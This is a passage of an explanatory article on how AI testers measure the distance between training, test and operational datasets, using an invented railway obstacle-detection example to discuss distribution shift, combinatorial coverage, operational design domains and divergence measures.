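# Measuring the distance between datasets in AI testing, and who should choose the metric

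## What a distance between datasets tells an AI tester

A distance between datasets is a number that measures how different two collections of data are. Developers train an image-based system on one collection of images. Testers, who evaluate the system but did not build it, run it on another, and users point it at scenes that appear in neither. Testers compute distances to judge whether their test images resembled those expected in use, and how far conditions can move from those of training before performance drops. Many such measures exist, and they can rank the same datasets differently, so it matters whether testers, developers, experts in the field of use, or standards bodies choose the metric.

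A distribution describes how likely different inputs, or pairs of an input and its correct label, are to occur in a setting. A dataset is a finite sample from a distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution in testing or use. Data from any distribution other than the training one are out-of-distribution data, and deployed models usually encounter such data. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on testing AI for the US Department of the Air Force, treats it as certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data.

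The running example is a fictional railway system with invented numbers. A camera on the front of a regional train films the track, and a neural network trained mostly on clear daylight images marks obstacles. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes a similar real project, safe.trAIn, which set out to build a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train.

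| Condition (invented figures) | Training images | Intended use | Test set A | Test set B | Obstacles detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 60% | 61.2% | 20% | 99% |
| Overcast daylight | 8% | 20% | 20.4% | 20% | 98% |
| Clear night | 2% | 12% | 12.2% | 20% | 95% |
| Rain | 0% | 6% | 6.1% | 20% | 92% |
| Night fog | 0% | 2% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

### Accuracy on held-out data

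Testers usually check a model by training it on part of the collected data and measuring its accuracy on the rest, the held-out set. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in a report on evaluating machine-learning models for the US Department of Defense, insists on this separation because a model can score well on its training data by memorising it. But accuracy on the held-out set is only an estimate of accuracy on data from the same distribution.

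Overall accuracy is the sum of the accuracy in each condition times that condition's share of the data. If obstacles are equally common in all five conditions, a held-out set with the training shares gives the railway system 0.90 × 99 + 0.08 × 98 + 0.02 × 95, or 98.8%. With the shares of the intended use, overall accuracy is 96.7%. The held-out set contains no information about rain or night fog, so the detection rate in night fog could be 40% or 90% without changing the 98.8%. More held-out images from the same source would not help, because, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory explains, a larger sample reduces the random fluctuation of the estimate but not the bias from too narrow a sample.

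*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured the gap for text classifiers that flag malicious prompts. One classifier scored 0.997 on held-out data from the same sources as its training data, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of malicious from harmless prompts and 0.5 means guessing. It scored 0.912 on datasets that were left out of its training entirely.

*Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable result for railway cameras. Bätz and colleagues took detectors trained on COCO, a large public set of everyday photographs, and trained them further on railway images. The better detector's score for finding people rose from 54.5 to 71.2 out of 100, even though people appear in everyday photographs too. They say the likely reason is the difference between ordinary photographs and railway scenes. Some of the gain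 may instead come from the detector learning the new dataset's labelling conventions.

### Three kinds of shift

For an input X with label Y, the joint distribution P(X, Y) factors as P(Y | X) P(X) or as P(X | Y) P(Y). *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for DataEval, a software toolkit for analysing datasets, sorts shifts by which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the input distribution, P(X), while the correct label for any given input stays the same. When the train enters fog, for example, a person on the track is still an obstacle, but the training set contains hardly any similar images. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports that, as expected, detectors trained only on clear weather did best on clear validation images and were noticeably less accurate on two foggy test sets.

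Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, P(Y), while the images within each class look the same as before. In an invented example, half the railway training images show an obstacle, but only one frame in 10,000 does on the line. If a detector finds 99% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear frames, 99% of its alarms are real on the training data, but only about 1% are real on the line.

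Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), while the inputs stay the same. Differences in railway rules could cause it. Yan and Bengtsson (2026) point out in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* that national authorities may set different size thresholds for a safety-critical obstacle. Under draft Swedish rules, for instance, the system should reliably detect a human-sized object and disregard paper debris and snow. The same image of a mid-sized crate between the rails could then be labelled "obstacle" in one country and "clear" in another.

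Real shifts often mix all three, as DataEval notes, but the distinction still matters when choosing a distance. The distance between two sets of unlabelled images is zero under pure concept drift, no matter how many errors the system now makes. A label shift usually increases the distance, because a different share of obstacles changes the overall mix of images, but a tester cannot tell from the number alone whether the weather changed or the frequency of obstacles did.

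### Whether the test covered the intended conditions

Testers use distances between datasets for two purposes. To check coverage, they compare the test data with the intended use and want a close match. To check robustness, they compare the training data with several test sets and want a wide range of distances, including some large enough for the system to fail.

Measuring coverage requires a statement of the intended conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) defines it as all the circumstances of use in which the designers mean the system to work safely. For railways, the German standards body DIN provides a taxonomy of such conditions for fully automated trains in its *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail*. A domain can be quite small, like the one Lefebvre Renard,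 Lébé and colleagues describe in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for a camera that inspects welds. Domain experts set acceptable conditions for image brightness, allowed rotations between −30° and +30°, and allowed the part to sit up to 5 millimetres out of place.

A domain of this kind specifies which conditions are included, but not how often they occur. For example, it may include fog without giving the share of journeys that take place in fog, which a tester needs to calculate a distance between distributions. The tester has to find that share elsewhere, such as in weather records and timetables, or do without it and measure combinatorial coverage, which is a count of the conditions and combinations of conditions in the test set.

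Where nobody has recorded the conditions, testers can compare the images themselves. They seldom compare pixels, since two photographs of the same scene a second apart can differ in almost every pixel. Instead, they compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent images. Similar images should have embeddings that lie close together, so testers can assess coverage by checking which regions of the embedding space contain test images and which are empty. The number of images does not show how much they cover. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* gives the example of 100,000 images from one afternoon at one location, which may cover far less of the intended use than 5,000 images deliberately gathered across sensors, times and weather. The results also depend on the network, because if it represents a foggy night and a clear one by nearly the same numbers, testers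 will not see when one of them is missing.

A test set can also be a small distance from the intended use and still have an obvious gap. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two columns of shares in the railway table, and it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. Test set A copies the intended use but leaves out night fog, and its distance from the intended use is 0.02. Test set B has equal shares of all five conditions, and its distance is 0.40. A is twenty times closer, but it is the worse test for a safety case, because night fog makes up 2% of use and accounts for more than a third of the obstacles that the system misses. A tester who uses A measures a detection rate of 97.9% and sees no sign of the problem. The raw rate on B is 84.8%, which poorly predicts performance on the line, but the tester also gets a rate for each condition.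 The tester can weight those rates by the intended shares to get the correct 96.7%, provided there are enough images in each condition.

Statistical tests on whole batches of images have the same problem. DataEval warns that a batch may pass such a test while containing a handful of real anomalies, too few to change the result, and recommends scoring individual images as well. Average accuracy has the same weakness. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually indicates the type of bird. Standard training on data with such misleading cues gives high average accuracy, yet accuracy on the worst subgroup of Waterbirds was 57.3%.

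### The robustness curve

For the robustness question, MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends plotting the model's performance against the distance between the training data and the test data, with the ordinary test set at distance zero. The tester assembles further test sets that differ more and more from the training data, runs the model on each, and joins the points. The distance at which the curve crosses the required level of performance is the amount of change the model tolerates.

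The report illustrates this with two imaginary models. One makes slightly more errors at distance zero but degrades slowly, while the other starts better but soon falls below the requirement. MIT Lincoln Laboratory prefers the model that degrades slowly. It also allows the requirement to loosen with distance, for example for data from a very different sensor. The requirement line on the plot can then slope downward, and somebody has to decide how steeply.

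The measure for the horizontal axis is easy to choose for single images with a known alteration. It is the angle for a rotation and the Euclidean norm for changes to pixel values. For whole datasets, the report names the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory, or "hand-crafted measures designed by domain experts", but does not say how to decide between them.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) plots a detector's measured performance against distance. The detector looks for drones from the ground, and the researchers tested it on one set of clear images with ten levels of synthetic fog added, so that only the fog varied. The horizontal axis is the fog's scattering coefficient, which is a hand-crafted distance. The detection score fell by 96% between clear air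 and the thickest fog. Most of the fall came in light to moderate fog, which a comparison of only "clear" and "foggy" images would have hidden. A second model, trained on foggy images as well as clear ones, did better at every fog level but scored 9.1% lower than the first in clear air, much like the slowly degrading model in the 2021 report.

The shape of that curve depends partly on how the fog was simulated. Levy Birkental and colleagues had no depth information, so their method puts the thickest fog at the centre of each image. Most of the drones are also there, because an operator kept the camera trained on them. Real fog at the same nominal density might produce a different slope, perhaps a gentler one.

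The great convenience of a hand-crafted axis is that the crossing point is already a condition of use. If the railway system's detection rate in daytime fog were 97% at 500 metres of visibility, 90% at 300 and 60% at 150 (these figures are also invented), a 90% requirement would mean that the operator must not rely on the camera below 300 metres. If the crossing point were instead a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.8, the operator couldn't act on it until someone worked out which weather produces that value.

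Whichever distance is chosen for the axis, a robustness curve also puts all differences between datasets in a single order, even differences as unlike as snow, fog and a new camera. Two test sets at equal distance from the training data can differ from it in unrelated ways, and the model may cope with one and fail on the other. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, includes only datasets on which standard models lost a good deal of performance, but it also discusses datasets with real shifts that caused no large drop. The baseline for this comparison is performance without a shift, which is the value at distance zero on a robustness curve. *WILDS* reports that this baseline was hard to define and needed a separate decision for each dataset.

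### Which properties of a metric a tester needs

Mathematicians call a distance d a "metric" only if it meets three conditions for all distributions P, Q and R. It must be zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It must be symmetric, so that d(P, Q) = d(Q, P). It must also satisfy the triangle inequality, d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R), which means that going from P to R through Q is never shorter than going directly. Total variation distance meets all three conditions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which is why it is called a "divergence".

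A tester needs the distance between identical distributions to be zero. Otherwise a robustness curve has no origin, and a perfect match between test and use would not show up as one. In practice the tester only has samples, and two samples from the same distribution almost never have a distance of exactly zero, so it helps to split the training set at random a few times and measure the distance that arises by chance. The tester can more easily give up the requirement that different distributions always have a positive distance. For example, a measure of fog density is zero between two datasets that differ only in the colour of the trains, which does not matter for a test of fog. A zero distance is a defect when the datasets differ in a way that affects detection.

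A distance between datasets doesn't have to be symmetric. On a robustness curve, the training data are always the reference, so only one direction matters. For coverage, a symmetric measure may even be worse, because leaving out a condition that occurs in use is a more serious flaw in a test set than including one that never occurs, which only wastes some effort. The Kullback-Leibler divergence reflects this difference. In the railway example, the divergence from the intended use to test set A is infinite, because night fog occurs in use but has probability zero in the test set. In the opposite direction it is 0.02, so the value means very little unless the tester also reports the direction.

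The triangle inequality is useful to a tester only when they cannot measure every distance directly. Suppose the tester has the shares for the training data and test set A, which are 0.29 apart, and the railway operator, which will not release its data, reports that test set A is 0.02 from the intended use. The distance from the training data to the intended use must then be between 0.27 and 0.31 (the actual distance is 0.30). The Kullback-Leibler divergence does not allow this inference.

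None of these conditions involves performance. The rule "0 if the distributions are identical, 1 if they differ at all" satisfies all of them, but on a robustness curve it would put light haze, night fog and a blocked lens at the same point.

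## Comparing operating conditions

A distance is more useful if it grows with the changes that affect the system. To build one, a tester can compare the conditions in which the camera recorded the images instead of their pixels. The tester lists the factors that could affect the system, such as light and weather, and divides each factor into values. The tester then labels every image in both datasets with its values and counts the values and combinations of values that occur in each dataset.

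Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives such a list for a system that detects obstacles in the track area of an automated train. The weather factors include rainfall, visibility, wind and the position of the sun. Wiesbrock adds season, time of day and temperature because the other factors depend on them. The list also includes the type of line, its curves, the signals and their states, and the roads that cross the track. Some of these labels are easy to obtain, since the time and place of a recording determine the season and the height of the sun. Others require weather records or someone to look at the images. Image networks lack hand-picked input features, so Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, suggest using such metadata instead.

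Each factor needs a finite number of values, so the tester has to divide continuous quantities such as visibility into ranges, and the choice of ranges affects the result. Meteorologists speak of fog when visibility drops below 1,000 metres. If "fog" is a single value, training images with 900 metres of visibility count as covering operation at 100 metres. Ten narrower ranges would expose that gap, but also many gaps that make no difference to the detector. According to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report for US defence testers, it is not always clear how to choose the ranges.

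### When a single quantity changes

If the datasets differ in only one physical quantity, the tester can use that quantity as the distance, as Levy Birkental and colleagues did with the density of fog. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used the angle of rotation in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on 1,000 other upright images and on 10,000 images at each of six angles. Accuracy was 99% on upright digits, 95% at 15 degrees, 75% at 30, 44% at 45 and 17% at 90, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

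Sorting the test sets by angle puts them in the right order, but equal increases in angle do not have equal effects. The first 15 degrees reduced performance by 4 percentage points, while the step from 30 to 45 degrees reduced it by 31.

The angle works as a distance because the researchers changed nothing else. On a railway, fog may come with darkness and a wet lens, and these have no common unit. The tester would have to decide how many metres of visibility are equivalent to an hour after sunset, or settle for qualitative levels such as "slightly different" and "very different".

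### Counting combinations

When several factors vary, testers can borrow from combinatorial testing, a method that software engineers use to find faults that appear only when certain settings come together. A t-way combination picks t factors and gives a value for each. "Night" is a one-way combination, and "night and rain" is a two-way combination, or pair. The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset D is

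CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that occur in D, Uₜ is the set of all valid ones, and the vertical bars stand for the number of elements. "Valid" excludes impossible combinations, such as snow at 30 °C.

Testers keep t small because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten factors with four values each have 720 pairs, 7,680 triples and more than a million complete combinations. A single image contains 45 pairs, so even a modest dataset can cover most of them. Software engineers justify a small t with the finding that most software faults come from interactions among two, three or four components. That finding is about conventional software, and a neural network might fail only when five conditions coincide.

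Coverage of every valid combination is not quite what a tester wants to know, since many of them will never occur on the line in question. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, therefore defined a measure that compares two datasets with each other. For operating data O and training data T, their set difference combinatorial coverage is

SDCCₜ(O \ T) = |Oₜ \ Tₜ| / |Oₜ|.

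This metric is the share of t-way combinations in the operating data that are absent from the training data. It is 0 if the training data contain all of these combinations and 1 if they contain none. A high value is bad, even though the metric has "coverage" in its name.

Suppose a new version of the railway system has two factors, light (day, dusk or night) and weather (clear, rain or fog). The table shows where each of the nine pairs occurs.

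| | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Training and operation | Training only | Operation only |
| Dusk | Training and operation | Neither | Neither |
| Night | Training and operation | Operation only | Neither |

The training data contain 4 of the 9 pairs, so their two-way coverage is 44%. Their one-way coverage is 5 of 6, because fog is the only single value they lack. All six single values occur in operation, so the one-way set difference is 1/6. Operation contains five pairs, and two of them, day-fog and night-rain, are absent from training, so the two-way set difference is 2/5. The one-way count shows that fog is missing but not that night-rain is, because the training data include rain (by day) and night (in clear weather).

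The correct label can be one of the factors too. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides also entitled *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the example of a classifier for huskies and wolves that had learned to detect snow instead. Its training data had no pictures of huskies in snow or wolves in towns. Counting single values would not have revealed this gap, because huskies, wolves, snow and towns were all present.

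The measure is easy to act on because it comes with a list of the missing conditions. A tester who finds a set difference of 2/5 can tell the developer to collect images of foggy days and rainy nights.

### Whether missing combinations predict errors

A combination missing from the training data is a reason to expect errors, but the network may still handle rain at night well if it has seen rain and night separately. The set difference is more useful to a tester if it is larger where the model makes more errors.

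In an early example, Lanus and Freeman report that a model trained on images of aircraft in southern California did worse in the north, while a model trained in the north did no worse in the south. According to the slides by Lanus and colleagues, the southern images contained 88% of the pairs found in the northern ones, so the set difference from south to north was 12%. The northern images contained 98% of the pairs found in the southern ones, so the set difference from north to south was 2%. The difference was larger for the transfer that hurt performance, but with only two transfers, a measure unrelated to errors would also have ranked them correctly half the time.

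For the rotated digits, Cody and colleagues described each image by four factors: the digit itself, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map of images that a separate network had learned. They then calculated the two-way set difference in both directions.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in rotated images, absent from upright ones | Pairs in upright images, absent from rotated ones |
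|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The network had trained on upright images, so a tester would naturally use the third column. It stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%. Only the last column, which measures the reverse direction, rises steadily as accuracy falls.

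The reverse set difference is a poor guide to coverage, though, because it counts conditions that never occur in use. If the railway operator ran the train only on clear days, the reverse set difference would be 75% and the ordinary one would be 0%.

The measure did better at picking out difficult images. Cody and colleagues split the images at each angle into those with at least one pair absent from training and those with none. At 15 degrees, accuracy was 81% on the images with a missing pair and 96% on the rest. At 45 degrees, the figures were 18% and 49%. Rotation cannot explain these differences, because both groups were rotated by the same angle. However, some digits may be both harder to read at an angle and more likely to form new pairs.

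The usefulness of the set difference also varies considerably between datasets. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, tried to reduce this variation with metric learning, which uses labelled examples to find a new representation that places items of the same class close together and items of different classes far apart. Their six open datasets were tables of measurements and categories rather than images, with 178 to 3,810 entries each. They transformed each dataset with three metric-learning methods and divided each dimension of the new representation into five ranges.

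They then trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. For each run, they calculated the set difference between the training data and the test items the classifier got right, and again between the training data and the items it got wrong. The further apart the two values were, the better they considered the measure at anticipating errors. Six datasets with t at 2, 3 and 4 gave 18 cases. In 10 of them, the best metric-learning method separated correct from incorrect classifications significantly better than the original features did. In 5 there was no significant difference, and in 3, all from a dataset on rice varieties, the original features did better.

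These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well metric learning works. Cody and Freeman chose the best of three methods for each case after seeing the results, and the methods had learned from all the data, including the test items and their labels. Group size is also a problem. Cody and Freeman used the reverse direction, counting training combinations absent from the test items, and a small group of items tends to lack more of them than a large one. A classifier with 90% accuracy gets nine times as many items right as wrong, so some of the separation would appear even if the errors were random. That might also explain why they found more separation where accuracy was higher. They themselves conclude that a significant dependence on the dataset remains.

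### Adding the frequencies

The set difference counts each combination once, however often it occurs. In another experiment, Cody and colleagues used two training sets, one of digits rotated 15 degrees and one that mixed rotations of 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They compared each with the same 30,000 images, rotated 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The two-way set differences were similar, at 7.8% and 7.0%. But 1,337 of the images contained a pair absent from the first training set, while only 232 contained a pair absent from the second.

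Several groups have since added frequency counts. The research centre's CODEX software shows the proportion of images that contain each combination, and NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* lists measures of how often combinations occur and how those frequencies differ between classes. In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed modelling the whole operational design domain as a probability distribution.

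When conventional software fails a test, an engineer can usually find and repair the faulty code, but a neural network that misclassifies an image has no faulty line of code to repair. Some errors will always remain, so the tester can only estimate how often they occur, and that estimate depends on the mix of test cases.

Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises cats more reliably than dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while another uses the opposite mix and measures 86%. The accuracy for the actual mix in Germany is 90.7%. Both tests cover all the relevant cases, so they are complete, but they are not representative because their proportions of cats and dogs differ from those in use.

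For the railway, Wiesbrock starts with an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in the track area, their properties and their relations. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes, such as a sharp curve on a regional line with a signal at medium distance. Each class is an abstract test case, and the model gives it a probability.

There are too many of these probabilities to enter by hand, so the tester specifies how often each value occurs on its own, for example from weather statistics, and describes how the factors depend on each other. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Suppose that it is warm 60% of the time and snows 10% of the time (invented figures). If the two were independent, it would be warm and snowing 6% of the time. If the tester adds the rule that it never snows in warm weather, all the snow must fall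 in the cold 40% of the time, and the probability of snow when it is cold becomes 25%. Overall, it still snows 10% of the time and is warm 60% of the time.

Looser relations need more work, such as temperature, which tends to rise until midday and then fall, but not on a fixed schedule. The tester draws a curve for the typical day, and the algorithm searches for the distribution that stays closest to it while preserving the overall frequencies of temperatures and times. This is an optimal transport problem. Another parameter allows the temperature to deviate from the curve.

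The dependencies between operating conditions can matter more than how often each condition occurs. If a train runs at night 20% of the time and in fog 5% of the time, it could run in night fog anywhere from 0% to 5% of the time. If night and fog were independent, the figure would be 1%, but fog often forms at night, so it may be several times higher. The tester needs joint records of time and weather, or a well-founded estimate of how often night and fog coincide.

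With the probabilities in place, the tester can draw test cases at random from the model and calculate how many are necessary. If the requirement allows a failure probability of at most p₀ and the tester expects the lower value p, Wiesbrock gives the number of cases as

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)².

Here α is the accepted risk of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, β is the accepted risk of passing one that only just reaches the limit, and the z values come from the normal distribution. For a limit of 1%, an expected rate of 0.5% and risks of 5% each, the formula gives about 3,130 cases. For a limit of one failure in a million and an expected rate of half that, it gives more than 31 million. Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation because labelled test data take a lot of work to obtain.

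A representative test also contains few images of rare conditions. In the table of the previous section, night fog makes up 2% of the intended use, so a representative set of 1,000 obstacle images would include about 20 from night fog. With so few images, the 40% detection rate in night fog would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Test set B, with equal shares of all five conditions, would have 200 such images and a standard error of about 3.5 points. If its results were weighted by the intended shares, test set B would also give a slightly more precise estimate of the overall rate than the representative set, with a standard error of 0.52 points against 0.56.

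The sample doesn't have to be representative as long as the tester re-weights the results. Wiesbrock describes re-weighting as a way to use existing test results, but cautions that it changes their statistical significance. Re-weighting cannot help with a class that has no test images, so the tests must also be complete.

Wiesbrock argues that the results of combinatorial testing are not valid for AI systems without information on how often conditions occur. That is right if the tester wants to estimate an overall failure rate. But Lanus and Freeman mostly use combinations to find gaps in the data, and it is useful to know that the data lacks rainy nights even before finding out how often it rains at night. The experiments Wiesbrock cites as evidence that even rough statistical models work better come from the author's own earlier work on a simple example.

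A system can meet its overall error limit and still fail seriously for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a system that must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion light-skinned people and 1 in 50 million dark-skinned people, which is 200 times as often, yet the average roughly meets the requirement. Wiesbrock therefore wants the tester to apply the limit to each group separately. A railway tester could likewise apply the limit separately to night fog.

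### Factors missing from the list

To compare operating conditions, a tester needs reliable condition labels and must know how often each condition occurs in use and which factors matter. National weather statistics are only a rough guide to how often conditions occur, since a line through a river valley will have more fog than the national average.

Labeling errors are a particular problem for measures that only record whether a combination is present. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 images of rain by day and none of rain at night. If annotators mislabel 0.1% of them as night images, the data will appear to include ten images of rain at night, and the measure will no longer show the gap. Requiring a minimum number of images for each combination helps, but only if the errors are rare. DataEval warns that annotators may disagree more under some conditions than others, depending for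 example on the time of day or image quality, so the labels may be least reliable in the conditions that are hard for the system.

An omitted factor is worse, because it can make coverage look complete. Suppose the railway developer collects the missing day-fog and night-rain images, reducing the two-way set difference from 2/5 to 0. But the photographers took all the night images in lamplit stations, and the train also runs along dark track at night. If the tester adds lamps on or off as a third factor, the operating data contain 14 pairs instead of 5, and one of them, night with the lamps off, is absent from the training data. The one-way count still shows no gap, because the training data include daytime images with the lamps off.

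The set difference with the new factor is 1/14, or 7%, although most of the night running may fall into that one pair. The omission also makes the frequencies misleading. Suppose the detection rate at night is 95% under lamps and 70% on dark track, and a tenth of night running is under lamps. If the test images also come from stations, the tester measures 95% for the night and weights it correctly, but the true rate is 72.5%.

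Wiesbrock says the tester should keep adding factors to divide the classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a class. "Night" doesn't meet this criterion because it includes both lit stations and dark track. But the tester would need to know the failure rates to apply the criterion, and Wiesbrock concedes that such a systematic division is hardly possible with realistic resources.

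The experiment with rotated digits provides evidence of the problem. When Cody and colleagues left out the region on the learned map, the correlation between coverage and error vanished. Their other factors hardly change when a digit is rotated, so the data no longer included the one condition that mattered. Even with the region included, the network recognised only 49% of the digits at 45 degrees whose pairs had all occurred in training. DataEval's *Coverage* gives a simpler example, a dataset with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. A typical metadata check would miss this gap, but DataEval's method, which compares the images themselves, can find it.

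Testers can find out which recorded factors matter. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center describes a procedure called systematic inclusion/exclusion. The researchers train a series of detectors, each on data that exclude one value of one factor, and keep everything else the same. They then compare each detector's performance on test images with and without the excluded value. They applied this to satellite images of aircraft, using 31 detectors, five factors and a randomly generated factor as a control. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both the share of aircraft found and the share of detections that were correct, while the control had no significant effect.

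Season had a significant effect only on the share of aircraft found. The slides by Lanus and colleagues give a p-value of 0.038 for this effect, which is weak evidence with fifteen comparisons. Viewing angle had no significant effect. Dropping such a factor from the list is useful because unimportant factors can also make coverage results misleading, as Lanus and Freeman point out.

The procedure requires training many detectors, and the number rises steeply when factors are combined. Five factors with six values each would need 30 detectors for the single values and 360 for the pairs. Many testers also receive a finished model and cannot train variants of it, so they would have to rely on a substitute that may be sensitive to different things. The procedure also works only for factors that somebody has recorded. If a tester's night images all come from lit stations, training more detectors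 would not reveal that dark track is a problem, but a train driver who knows the line might mention it straight away.

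## Comparing images without using labels or the model

A tester who suspects that the list of conditions is incomplete can compare the images themselves, without using labels or running the detector. The tester has to decide how to turn each image into numbers, and then which formula to use to measure the distance between the two resulting collections. A poor method of turning images into numbers can make the result of any formula misleading, though most discussions of distance measures concentrate on the formula.

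### What represents an image

A digital image is already a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The obvious distance between two images is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at every pixel. It is a poor guide to what a scene contains. Suppose a person stands on the track in front of an even background. In a second image the person has stepped sideways by their own width, and in a third they have left. The second image differs from the first in twice as many pixels as the third does, so by pixel distance the image of the empty track is closer to the original than the image of the same person half a metre further over.

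Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, showed that the problem carries over to whole datasets. They used images of celebrity faces and bedrooms to test which distances are reliable for comparing real photographs with artificial ones. In one experiment, they drew two separate sets of 2,000 real photographs and altered a growing share of the second set, shifting the images by up to 4 pixels or rotating them by up to 15 degrees. A face moved by 4 pixels is still the same face, so a good distance should stay constant. When computed on pixels, every measure they tried indicated that the altered photographs came from a different distribution. When computed on embeddings from a 34-layer network trained on everyday photographs, the measures hardly changed.

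Comparing pixels also gave misleading results in the opposite direction. The researchers sorted the photographs into 50 clusters and made the dataset less varied by replacing the images in more and more clusters with the cluster's centre. In pixel space, the Wasserstein distance (explained below) between the real photographs and this less varied set was smaller than the distance between two sets of real photographs. This is because a cluster's centre is an average image, which is moderately close to everything in the cluster, while two real images can be far apart.

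The tester can instead reduce each image to a simple property, such as its mean brightness, contrast or sharpness. This needs no network, works with fairly few images, and gives a result anyone can interpret. If contrast is much lower in the new images, for example, the cause may be fog or a dirty lens. But a clear track and a track with a person on it can have the same mean brightness, and a floodlit station at midnight may be as bright as open track on a dull afternoon. Like a list of conditions, a simple property also reveals only differences the tester thought to measure.

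To get an embedding, the tester runs the image through a pretrained network, the encoder, and takes the values from one of its last layers. The encoder in the 2018 experiment produced 512 numbers for each image. Xu and colleagues also tried two other encoders trained on everyday photographs and got very similar results. An encoder with random weights was good enough for one measure, maximum mean discrepancy, but it made the Wasserstein distance unstable.

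An embedding that is insensitive to small shifts and rotations is convenient for comparing scenes, but those changes may affect the system under test. In the digit experiment by Cody and colleagues, a 15-degree rotation lowered the network's accuracy by 4 percentage points. A tester who wants to know what happens if the camera slips in its mount needs a distance that responds to rotation, and the angle itself would be better than an embedding. Embeddings also describe the image as a whole. A person 300 metres down the line fills very few pixels, so their presence may barely change the embedding, even though the detector is meant to find them.

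### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Once the images have been converted to numbers, there are dozens of formulas to choose from. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Germany's national metrology institute, catalogues 60 measures of data quality for medical AI, including 18 that describe or compare distributions. Each has a card with its formula, prerequisites and known pitfalls. Most of these pitfalls apply equally to images of railway track. The catalogue includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein distance, the Fréchet Inception Distance, maximum mean discrepancy and the Kernel Inception Distance, all explained below.

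The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

To calculate the KL divergence for brightness, the tester divides the brightness scale into bins, finds the share of each dataset that falls into each bin x, and adds up the terms. The result is the average, over images from P, of the logarithm of how many times more common that level of brightness is in P than in Q.

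The divergence is infinite if any bin contains images from P but none from Q, as happened with night fog when P was the intended use and Q was test set A. Becker and colleagues recommend smoothing, which gives empty bins a small probability. The result then depends largely on the probability chosen. The divergence is 0.04 if the tester gives night fog a probability of one in a thousand in test set A, and 0.18 if the tester chooses one in a million.

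Bins are also impractical for embeddings. Even with only two bins per number, an embedding of 512 numbers would produce 2⁵¹² cells, nearly all of them empty. The tester has to compare only a few properties or assume the embeddings follow a known distribution, usually the normal one.

Two variants avoid some of these difficulties. The Population Stability Index adds the divergences in both directions, so it is symmetric. By the rule of thumb on its card, a value below 0.1 is a very slight change and a value above 0.2 is a significant one. These thresholds don't depend on any model, so a "significant" change may make no difference to the detector. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each dataset with the average of the two. It never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, and works with empty bins, but according to its card it is worse at detecting very rare events.

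### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one dataset into the other. People often explain it with heaps of earth, where the effort is the amount of earth times the distance it has to travel. For images x₁, …, xₙ in one dataset and y₁, …, yₘ in the other,

W(P, Q) = min Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ),

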